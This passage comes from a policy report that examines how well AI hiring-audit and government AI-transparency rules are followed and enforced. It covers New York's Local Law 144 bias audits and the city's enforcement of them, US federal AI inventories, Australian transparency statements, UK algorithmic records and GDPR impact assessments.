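Applicants can usually decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. The auditor must leave applicants with missing information out of the ratios and report how many there were. Some applicants were missing this information in 83% of the audits, and in several they far outnumbered the rest.

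Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown. The group's true selection rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool had rejected them all. It would be highest if they all belonged to it and the tool had selected them all:

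lowest rate = *s* / (*n* + *x*)

highest rate = (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing the group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the top group's reported rate gives the range for its impact ratio. The table shows this calculation for a group with 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 40. It assumes that there are another 50 applicants whose group is unknown and that the top group's rate is 0.5.

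| Treatment of the 50 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 40 / 100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All in this group, none selected | 40 / 150 ≈ 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All in this group, all selected | 90 / 150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |

The published ratio of 0.8 is thus compatible with anything from about 0.53 to 1.2. At the upper end, this group would have outranked the top group and replaced it as the comparator.

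The researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The method's assumption is extreme and can't be true of every group at once, because the same 50 people can't all be Asian and all be Black. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, and found that 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the group in the example made up a fifth of known applicants, it would gain 10 of the 50 under this assumption, and its ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91.

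Both percentages give the share of ratios that could be below 0.8, given the published data. They don't estimate how many tools had a ratio that low. The milder assumption may be too mild, since the researchers' reading of earlier work suggested that people who withhold their details probably differ from those who give them.

Auditors could narrow the range with information that employers already have. An employer may not know an unknown applicant's race, but it knows whether the tool selected that person. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants. In the worst case for the group, only the 30 rejected applicants belonged to it, so its selection rate is 40 / 130 and the ratio is 0.62. In the best case, only the 20 selected applicants belonged to it, so the rate is 60 / 120 and the ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish results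 for unknown applicants, along with ranges like these.

### How often the ratios fell below 0.8

Two studies of these audits seem to contradict each other, mostly because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues reported that 96% of the ratios they examined were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

| What the researchers counted | Study | Result |
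|---|---|---|
| Single impact ratios | Wright and colleagues | 9 of 386 below 0.8 (about 2%) |
| Sets of ratios within an audit, such as all those by race | Gerchick and colleagues | 23% had at least one below 0.8 |
| Whole audits | Gerchick and colleagues | 53% had at least one below 0.8 |

Even if few impact ratios are low, many audits can have at least one, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 41% of such audits (1 − 0.977^23) would have at least one low ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in certain audits, which would reduce this share. The two collections also differ in size and period.

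Wright and colleagues describe the 96% figure in one place as a share of audit reports, but they had only 13 different reports, and no whole number of reports out of 13 comes to 96%. The figure must refer to individual ratios, although nine of 386 below the line would leave nearly 98% above it. The wording has already led *Applied and Filtered* to cite the figure wrongly as a share of audits.

The share of individual ratios that are low measures how often a group does much worse than the most selected one. The share of audits with at least one low ratio indicates how many tools might need a closer look, but it rises with the number of groups compared, and some low ratios will be due to chance. All the low ratios in the Gerchick collection involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White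 group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

The published audits may also be more favourable than the unpublished ones. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues learned that, before their study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York. These accounts make selective publication plausible, but it can't have been universal, since more than half of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a low ratio.

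### What auditors say about getting the data

The calculation is simple, but the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had trouble obtaining the data for it. Vendors often hold the records and may regard them as commercially sensitive. One interviewee described vendors as the main adversary and said the auditors had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what they needed. Others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access.

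Some clients resisted too. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Another auditor's clients did not record sex or ethnicity and so concluded that their tools could not be biased. The rules forbid auditors to infer missing data on race or sex, but interviewees said that some still inferred it from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

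Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose their data. One said in an interview that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that their own firm would never do this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the data in some published audits did not come from New York, because of the population figures the audits report. They recommend that auditors use only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports that appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

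A company can also alter its data before the auditor sees them, a risk that *Access Denied* (2025) calls "faking fairness". Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to submit applications they choose to a tool and see the results. An auditor could then, for instance, submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name, without seeing the vendor's code. The auditor would still need the employer's records to learn how the employer uses the scores.

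Some auditors already do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes one firm's method, which also examines how a company governs its tool and assesses the tool's risks. The firm considers both necessary to calculate impact ratios rigorously enough. More demanding audits would bring auditing firms more work, which is a reason for caution about their recommendations, though not about their reports of obstacles.

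Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that any regulator that requires independent audits should re-examine a small random sample of those audits in depth, running the system alongside its developers and the original auditor to check that the data were genuine. Most audits would cost no more than they do now, but a company that supplied false data would risk being caught.

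## Auditing the agency that enforces the New York law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has re-examined some of the published bias audits, though in less depth than Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend. It looked at 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors then checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. His office audits state and local agencies, and it examined the companies only to check the department's work.

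### From a complaint to a penalty

A case under Local Law 144 usually begins with a complaint. On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that, for example, used a tool without the required bias audit. People can complain online or call 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. The person who answers has to recognise that the call is about a hiring tool and send it to DCWP. These calls are easy to misdirect because a different agency handles complaints about discrimination in hiring.

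The department must then decide whether the tool is an AEDT, which depends on how much weight the employer gives its output. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department has acknowledged having limited technical expertise and has an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help with such questions. If the tool is in scope, the department checks the bias audit, the published summary and the notices to candidates. It may also start a review without a complaint.

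If the department finds a violation, it can seek a civil penalty before the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings, the city's administrative court. The city's lawyers can also ask an ordinary court to order the employer to comply.

The department's power to obtain evidence is less clear. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes, and may start with a request for information. But WilmerHale is mainly describing how the department enforces the city's Consumer Protection Law, which covers the sale, lease or loan of consumer goods and services. A job application does not obviously fit that description, so a rejected applicant may not be entitled to restitution or the law's other remedies. A further complication is that software vendors often hold the data, but Local Law 144 places its duties on employers.

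### How many violations an employer has committed

The New York City Council set a maximum fine of $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day. Each later violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a candidate a required notice.

Lawyers and journalists have summarised these provisions differently. DLA Piper gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 "per violation per day", while Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) gives it as $1,500 "per day per tool". The resulting totals can differ greatly. Suppose an employer screens ten candidates a day for 20 days, with no bias audit and no notices. The table shows the maximum total penalty under three ways of counting.

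| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day of unlawful use | $500 + 19 × $1,500 | $29,000 |
| Each day for each tool, if the employer uses two tools | 2 × $500 + 38 × $1,500 | $58,000 |
| Each candidate who received no notice | 10 × $500 + 190 × $1,500 | $290,000 |

The law's wording supports the last method, at least for notices. Under that method, an employer that screens thousands of applicants could owe millions of dollars, far more than the $547,500 a year that Wright and colleagues calculated for withholding an audit. But no widely reported case has tested any of these methods, so employers have little basis for estimating their risk.

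### Testing the complaint system

The Comptroller's auditors examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the audit's methods. The auditors interviewed staff at the department, the technology office and the Commission on Human Rights, read internal procedures and examined call-centre data. Outside researchers had been unable to see most of this material. Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits under the law and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces it.

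The auditors also tested the system by calling 311 with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Callers often ended up at other agencies, and one was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

The number of calls was apparently small. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog and a weaker source than the law firms, says 3 of 12 calls went to the right place, which matches the 75% failure rate. With so few calls, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 47% to 91%. Even at 47%, the city would be losing nearly half of the complaints made by phone.

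The department received few real complaints. RiskTemplate reports two in the two years. Cunningham and Witt give no number but agree that there were very few. An earlier article, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, quoted a department spokesperson as saying there had been none. Timko and Schmidt write that "many complaints" were unresolved or poorly reviewed, which is hard to reconcile with a total of two unless they also counted enquiries or test calls.

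Bad routing can explain only part of the low number of complaints. If both complaints came by phone and only a quarter of such calls got through, people would have made about eight complaints in two years, still a tiny number for a city with millions of workers. A more important reason is probably that applicants rarely know that software has scored them. Some may also have had nothing to complain about, since the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service.

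The auditors criticised the department for not investigating why it received so few complaints. The department had also done little to tell the public or employers about the law, and its online instructions did not explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool. Fixing the phone line would help only people who already suspect a violation.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The department had reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union identified as having published bias audits, and it found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public.

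The gap between the two reviews is easier to explain than a gap between studies that collected different documents, because both reviews covered the same companies. It must come mostly from how the reviewers worked, what standard they applied, or changes to the websites between the reviews.

The auditors blamed the department's methods. Its staff had not followed the Enforcement Workbook, the formal procedure for such reviews, or consulted the technology office. According to DLA Piper, the auditors thought these failures probably extended beyond the 32 companies. Their explanation is plausible, since a reviewer who checks only that a document exists will miss a flawed calculation. But the auditors may also have read the law more strictly than the department did, and some of the rules leave room for disagreement, such as how much historical data is enough for a "statistically significant"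 audit.

#### Why the violations are only possible ones

The 17 findings are suspicions that someone would need to investigate. Under the city's rules, for example, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop or distribute the tool or has a direct financial interest in the employer or vendor. A reviewer may notice a worrying connection on a website but would need contracts or accounts to show that it broke the rule. Even an out-of-date or very poor bias audit may be legal if the employer has stopped using the tool or published it voluntarily.

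How badly the department performed also depends on how many of the 17 were real violations. Suppose the one problem it found was real and the auditors found it too.

| Real violations among the 17 | Share that the department found |
|---|---|
| 17 | 6% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |

The department looks poor in every row, but missing 16 violations is much worse than missing one. The Comptroller's office could not settle how many the department missed, because it audits agencies and has no power to penalise employers under Local Law 144.

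#### Why 17 out of 32 is not a violation rate

One company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, so the count doesn't show what share of the 32 companies had one. If each company had at most one potential violation in each of the four areas, the 17 could belong to as few as five companies, or 16% of the group. If each belonged to a different company, the share would be 53%.

Neither percentage would apply to the whole city, because the department chose companies that had already published a bias audit. That excluded every case of "null compliance", in which an employer has published nothing. Employers that publish may be more careful than those that don't, or their mistakes may just be easier to see. The re-check is good evidence that the department overlooked possible defects in published documents, but it provides almost no evidence about how many employers should have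 published a document and didn't.

The auditors searched for such employers in recent cases at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. A discrimination case about screening software, for example, may name both the employer and the product. The city could then ask that employer for its bias audit without waiting for an applicant to find out about the software. The department had not routinely followed up such leads or tracked when companies' yearly audits were due.

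### The department's reply

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also promised to consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audit requirement and review bias audits more thoroughly. Its investigators would interview people, ask for demonstrations of the software and read technical documentation where appropriate.

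It would not commit itself to three other proposals:

- research into why it received so few complaints;
- procedures for finding possible violations without waiting for complaints;
- a full investigation of the potential violations that the auditors had identified.

The last recommendation is probably the one the agency accepted in part, because it said it might review selected cases. Unless it reviews all 17, nobody will find out how many were real violations.

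The department defended its reliance on complaints by saying that its resources were limited and that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. The argument about resources has some force. The department enforces many other laws, including those on paid leave and work schedules, and searching for unlawful hiring software could take a lot of staff time if most tools fall outside the law's narrow scope. By contrast, a worker who complains of unpaid leave has already identified an employer and a grievance.

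The second argument is weaker. Evidence of widespread non-compliance would have had to come from complaints or from the department's own reviews, and the auditors had found serious faults in both. The Comptroller did not prove that non-compliance was widespread either, but the department declined the two proposals most likely to settle the question. Most of the changes it accepted would help it deal with complaints it receives and bias audits it already knows about. An employer that uses a covered tool, publishes nothing and attracts no complaint would still have little reason to expect the department to check on it.

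Agencies may also accept recommendations without fully carrying them out. In 2026 the Comptroller's office found that the city had only partly implemented the office's 2023 recommendations on government agencies' own use of AI (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

### Enforcement in 2026

The department does not appear to have fined any employer under Local Law 144 in 2026, announced an investigation under it or changed the rules that define an AEDT. It could have opened investigations without announcing them. In August 2026, its web page on the law still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

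The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over around the start of the year. WilmerHale describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division that can support complex investigations. The extra money weakens the department's argument that it lacks the resources to look for violations, although Levine has many other uses for it. His early priorities have included personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, as well as algorithmic decision-making.

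The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out the city's AI strategy in a speech around the end of September, emphasizing the enforcement of existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement. In November, WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools, pricing models and customer-service chatbots. The new rules it described as pending covered fees and chatbots, not hiring.

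Law firms have been predicting stricter enforcement of the hiring law since the Comptroller's report came out. DLA Piper told employers in January that they might face more frequent investigations and higher penalties. In late August, Cunningham and Witt were still writing that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department followed the recommendations. These firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to take the risk seriously, and their warnings are not evidence that the department has acted.

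The city's own statistics are of limited help. DCWP's *Worker Protection Data 2025* lists how long cases took to resolve, with separate lines for paid leave, scheduling, freelancers, delivery workers and commuter benefits, but none for hiring tools. Any such cases may be in the "Other" category, where cases took 37 days. A separate line for hiring tools, even if it showed no cases, would let the public see whether the department was using the law.

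The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Depending on its design, the study could help establish how widely employers use such tools, which neither the Cornell researchers nor the Comptroller's auditors knew.

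## Checking the records that governments must publish about their own AI

Several governments require their own departments and agencies to publish records of how they use AI. Researchers can take an official directory of these bodies and check each one, whereas nobody has a list of the New York employers that use hiring software. The denominator of the compliance rate should be much more certain as a result. But researchers in the United States and Australia still had to work out for themselves which bodies the rules covered, and their results depend heavily on how they did it.

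The legal force of these duties varies. In the United States, they began in executive orders, and Congress later wrote one of them into a statute. The Australian and British duties rest on government policy alone. None of the three governments fines an agency that fails to publish. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) reports that a breach in Australia has no set consequences and that courts have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a mere policy.

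### Forty-five instructions to American agencies

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford checked whether the US government had carried out its own early laws on AI. They took a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and split them into separate instructions, such as publishing a report within 90 days. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that someone had carried out each one. Where an instruction was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

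The study's headline result is that fewer than 40% of 45 requirements could be verified as implemented, but its detailed results show a lower share. The text gives a count of 11, but the percentages only add up if the count was 12, or 27%.

| Law | Implemented | Not implemented | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 9 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| 2020 order | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
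| All | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

The counts for each law are calculated from the paper's percentages, on the assumption that two of its column headings are swapped. The reason for this assumption is that, according to the text, agencies had met none of the Act's four deadlines.

More than half of the instructions are in the "unclear" column, so the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 84%. This resembles the null compliance that Wright and colleagues found among employers, but here the duty certainly applied, and outsiders could not see whether anyone had performed it.

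The seven clear failures are more informative. The Office of Personnel Management had not created a job category for AI specialists or estimated how many the government needed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the White House, had not issued its guidance on buying and using AI. Some of the documents that did appear were about 16 months late.

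### Which agencies published an inventory

The 2020 order also told agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and official guidance set a deadline of March 2022. To find out which agencies had done so, Lawrence and colleagues started from a sourcebook listing 278 federal agencies. They removed defence and intelligence bodies and 19 independent regulators, all of which the order exempts, and were left with 220. They looked for each agency's inventory at the web address that the guidance recommended, through a general web search, with the agency's own search function and in the library at AI.gov.

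An agency without an inventory may have no AI, so the researchers repeated the count for agencies with more than 400 employees, and then for those where an earlier survey had found machine learning. That survey was done for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The researchers also counted in two ways, either treating a sub-agency such as the Federal Aviation Administration separately or crediting its uses to the parent department.

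| Group | No inventory, sub-agencies separate | No inventory, parent level |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known AI uses | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The paper's summary says that "nearly half of agencies" failed to publish an inventory, which is the figure in the last row, the one most favourable to the government. That row is slightly inconsistent with the paper's text, which reports that 11 of the 23 parent-level agencies had an inventory. That would leave 12 without one, or 52%.

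The 47% is better evidence of non-compliance than the 76%, but it could be higher or lower than the true violation rate. Some of the 49 agencies may only have been considering AI at the time of the survey, and others may have stopped using it by 2022. The order also exempts research, sensitive uses and AI built into common commercial products. But agencies had probably adopted more AI since the survey, which used a narrower definition of AI than the order's.

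Some omissions are obvious without this reasoning. Customs and Border Protection runs a public website about its facial recognition at the border, but the Department of Homeland Security's inventory did not list the system. The Department of Housing and Urban Development declared that it had no relevant AI uses, although the survey had found at least one. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three of its offices, while a fourth office had said in 2020 that it had "over 60 AI-enabled projects underway". The researchers could find these omissions because they had an independent record of what the agencies used.

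The 2019 order had produced even less. It required agencies with the power to regulate AI to publish plans for doing so, and only five of 41 had. The researchers drew up the list of 41 themselves, after asking a member of the responsible committee which agencies the order covered and getting no answer. One of the five plans, from the Department of Energy, had "None" written in every section.

### What had changed by 2024

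Two years later, a Stanford team that again included Ho examined 266 agencies, using information that was public on 20 October 2024. By then, a 2023 executive order and OMB's instructions required each agency to name a chief AI officer and to publish either a plan for complying with the instructions or a statement that it did not use AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 major agencies had published a plan or statement. The team compared this 86% with the 12% from 2022 and concluded that implementation had improved significantly.

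The two groups differ, though. The 35 were the 24 departments and agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include all the largest, and 11 other large bodies. The 41 included 19 independent regulators, some of them small. Of the other 22, five (23%) had published in 2022. All 24 of the Chief Financial Officers Act agencies published in 2024, five of them a little late. So the biggest agencies did improve, even on this fairer comparison. Among the other 231 agencies in the sample, only 25 (11%) had published anything, although a parent department's plan may have covered some of the rest.

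Several things had changed at once. The White House was paying much more attention, a named official in each major agency was now responsible, and OMB had set a standard web address for inventories. Congress had also put the inventory requirement into the 2023 defence authorisation act. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Wang and colleagues examined officers, plans and budgets, so their figures do not show whether more agencies publish inventories or whether those inventories are more complete. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but agencies still had to publish inventories. Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) noted in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* that American agencies still had to assess and register their AI systems, and to stop using any system they had not assessed and registered.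 The requirement to stop using a system is a stronger sanction than any in the original orders, if it is enforced.

### Four compliance rates for Australia

The same scholars were mainly interested in their own government. Since February 2025, a policy run by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has required most federal bodies to publish an "AI transparency statement" explaining how they use AI and with what safeguards. The policy only encourages corporate bodies, which are legally separate from the government, to publish one, and it does not apply to defence and intelligence.

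When Bello y Villarino and colleagues began their search in August 2025, they could find no public list of the bodies required to publish statements and no central collection of the statements. The information commissioner's office gave them a list with 224 entries. They retrieved the text of 29 statements through an automated Google search of government websites, then searched each body's own site, which brought the number of links to 101. They reported a compliance rate of "around 45%" but warned that some of the 224 were not required to publish.

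The DTA then sent the researchers a list of 92 bodies, which they understood to be every body it considered bound by the policy. It regarded all 92 as compliant. One of them, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it. Another five belong to Parliament, which the researchers think the policy does not cover. The researchers had also found statements from 23 bodies that were not on the list. In their full report, Weatherall and colleagues analysed 110 statements and named 30 bodies that might be bound but for which they could find no statement.

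A second team, from the national research agency CSIRO and two universities, was working at almost the same time. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) counted 173 bodies as bound by the publication requirement in November 2025. They found statements for 101 and none for the other 72.

| Basis of the count | With a statement | Treated as bound | Rate |
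|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney team's first results | 101 | 224 | 45% |
| Pan and colleagues | 101 | 173 | 58% |
| DTA's list, plus all 30 missing bodies | 92 | 122 | 75% |
| DTA's list alone | 92 | 92 | 100% |

The number of statements hardly varies, so nearly all of the difference between 45% and 100% compliance comes from deciding which bodies had to publish. The difference is this large even though the government can name all of its bodies.

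The DTA considers the 30 missing bodies out of scope, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), an announcement by ADM+S, the research centre behind the Sydney study. The DTA is clearly right about some of them, such as the Reserve Bank and the National Gallery, which are corporate bodies. Weatherall and colleagues still believe the policy should bind at least some of the 30.

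The set of bodies required to publish also seems to have changed. As the Sydney team had recommended, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has since put a central list online, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*. In March 2026, its mandatory section included the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which had not been among the 92 in November, and the Net Zero Economy Authority, the successor to one of the 30 missing bodies. The list will make future searches far quicker, but it omits bodies that owe a statement and have not published one, and the DTA does not validate the statements it lists.

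### Statements that meet the standard and explain little

Some Australian statements are detailed. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and deals directly with the public. Many other statements are much vaguer. In 14 of the 110 that Weatherall and colleagues read, the body said it did not use AI, and in another five the researchers could not tell whether it did.

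The standard requires an agency to describe uses where the public may interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. The Treasury replied in nearly the same words that it had no such uses, so a reader cannot tell whether the public never encounters the Treasury's AI or encounters it with a member of staff involved. Agencies repeated or paraphrased the standard in this way in 19 of the 110 statements. They were complying with the standard, and the researchers blame its drafting, which combines three separate questions. Another 14 statements did not address human oversight at all. Seven of those came from agencies that were using AI and were therefore in breach, which anyone can verify by reading the statements.

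The two teams' findings on monitoring differ, but both can be right because the teams looked for different things. Pan and colleagues labelled sentences by topic, so a general assurance about oversight was enough to count, and they found content on monitoring in more than 92% of statements. Weatherall and colleagues looked for a process, and wrote that very few agencies set out how they monitor or evaluate their AI. A regulator that checked only whether statements mentioned monitoring would get the higher figure.

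Pan and colleagues also measured how easy the statements are to read. The median length was 498 words, about a ninth of the length of the app privacy policies they used for comparison, but the statements were just as hard to read, requiring some college education. They used GPT-5 to score each statement against the government's guidance on plain language, and none passed the test for simple words, though a human checked only ten of the scores. Ordinary government web pages did almost as badly, so the difficult wording is probably a habit of official writing more than a way of hiding AI.

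### British records, from voluntary to mandatory

The United Kingdom asks for a separate record of each tool. It published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, but the standard was voluntary at first and few public bodies used it. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, the government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. A phased rollout began the next month, but the government did not publish the rules on which organisations and tools the standard covers until December 2024.

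In May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of which officials had added in the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). So the voluntary standard and the first weeks of the rollout had produced about six records in two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

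The jump from six records to 59 is good evidence that the mandate made a difference, because there was no comparable rise while the standard was voluntary. But the mandate doesn't explain all the records, since at least ten came from local councils and the devolved administrations, which it does not cover.

A compliance rate is harder to calculate, because each organisation decides which of its own tools the mandate covers. The mandate applies to tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, or that deal directly with the public. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every such tool that departments had identified as of March that year, and it did so. The rate for identified tools is therefore 100%, much as it was for Australia's 92 listed bodies. This rate excludes tools that a department overlooked, judged to be out of scope or adopted after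 March 2025, and it also excludes the tools of associated public bodies. Bello y Villarino and colleagues pointed out that, in October 2025, many high-risk systems known to British civil society groups were still missing from the register.

In *Government Departments*, a minister, Ian Murray (2026), told Parliament in February that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use, so nobody in government can say how many there are. He also said that the government enforces the standard through funding. When a team asks for money for a tool in scope, it must promise to publish a record before it receives the funds. The government therefore checks when the team needs something, which neither the early American orders nor the Australian policy did. However, it checks only that the team has made the promise, and it may never check a tool that needs no new money.

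In its 2026 follow-up audit, the State Comptroller's office found that New York City, too, still relies on agencies to report the AI tools they use. If an agency forgets a tool or decides that it doesn't count, the city's central office can discover the omission only through another source, such as purchasing records or a news story.

### Too few experts, or nobody checking

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the American failures mainly to a lack of capacity. They argue that agencies have too few staff, too little technical expertise and too little committed leadership to carry out what the White House and Congress ask of them, and that vague instructions make this worse. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020. Agencies report similar problems. In 28 of the 42 compliance plans that Wang and colleagues read, agencies named barriers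 to using AI responsibly, most often related to money, expertise and technical infrastructure.

The difference between large and small agencies fits this explanation. In 2022, 47 of the 125 larger agencies had their AI uses in an inventory, compared with five of the 95 smaller ones (calculated by subtracting the larger agencies from the totals for all 220). But small agencies are also more likely to have no AI to report, and less likely to hear from the White House if they report nothing. Agencies' own accounts of what held them back are also weak evidence, because an agency that blames its budget may be given more money.

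Other evidence is hard to explain by a lack of capacity alone. An Australian statement is about 500 words long, and an American agency with nothing to declare needs a single sentence. Writing either doesn't require a machine learning specialist, although finding every AI system in a large department may well require one. When American compliance improved, attention from senior officials had clearly increased, but there was little sign of new money. In the 2024 study, 65% of agencies had not specifically requested funds for AI, and 89% of the chief AI officers were existing officials given an extra title.

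Publicity may work in a similar way. Lawrence and colleagues released their first findings in December 2022, and within months several agencies that had been silent, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, posted an inventory or an explanation. Their staffing can't have changed much in that time. But Congress was making the inventory a statutory duty around the same date, so the timing doesn't prove that publicity was the cause. All but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory late were under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which gives OMB more authority over their finances. The researchers take this as a sign that the White House matters to compliance.

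None of these studies was designed to test one explanation against the other. Lawrence and colleagues recorded whether documents existed, but did not measure how many AI specialists each agency had. They say they cannot rule out other causes, such as agencies giving less weight to orders from a president about to leave office. The absence of checks seems the better explanation for a missing document, at least at large agencies. A lack of capacity probably matters more for work that takes expertise, such as estimating the government's need for AI staff. It may also explain why only nine of the 42 American plans described how the agency would put safeguards on generative AI into practice, although 25 mentioned internal guidance on the technology.

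The DTA could test this at almost no cost. It could write to a random half of the agencies whose statements leave out something the standard requires, point out the gap and set a date for correcting it. If those agencies fixed their statements and the others did not, a shortage of experts would not have been the reason for the gaps.

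## Interviews, surveys and access requests under the GDPR

Organisations usually do not publish their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), so researchers cannot count them on websites the way they counted bias audits in New York and transparency statements in Australia. Most of the evidence on DPIAs comes from the professionals who write them. Replies to access requests under Article 15 are also private, but researchers can recruit customers to file requests and share the replies.

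### When the GDPR requires a DPIA

Article 35 names three kinds of processing that always count as high-risk and so require a DPIA:

- evaluating people systematically and extensively by automated means, and using the results for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- handling sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions, on a large scale;
- monitoring a public area systematically and on a large scale.

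The item on automated evaluation does not require a machine to make the decision alone, so a bank that scores loan applicants may need a DPIA even if a loan officer makes the final decision. National regulators publish lists of other kinds of processing that require a DPIA. For processing that is not listed, the organisation judges for itself whether the risk is high, much as a New York employer judges how much weight it gives a hiring score.

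An organisation must describe the processing, its risks and the safeguards. If it has a data protection officer, who monitors its compliance with the GDPR, it must also ask for the officer's advice. It must seek the views of the people whose data it will use "where appropriate", but the GDPR does not prescribe a method for doing so.

According to *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024), an organisation has to consult the regulator only if the DPIA shows a high risk that it has found no adequate way to reduce. It must do so before the processing begins, and the regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice. The organisation itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It also need not publish the DPIA, and *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023) gives this as one reason why the process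 lacks transparency. The organisation thus assesses the risks of a project it wants to launch, as a frontier developer does under SB 53, and outsiders rarely see the DPIA.

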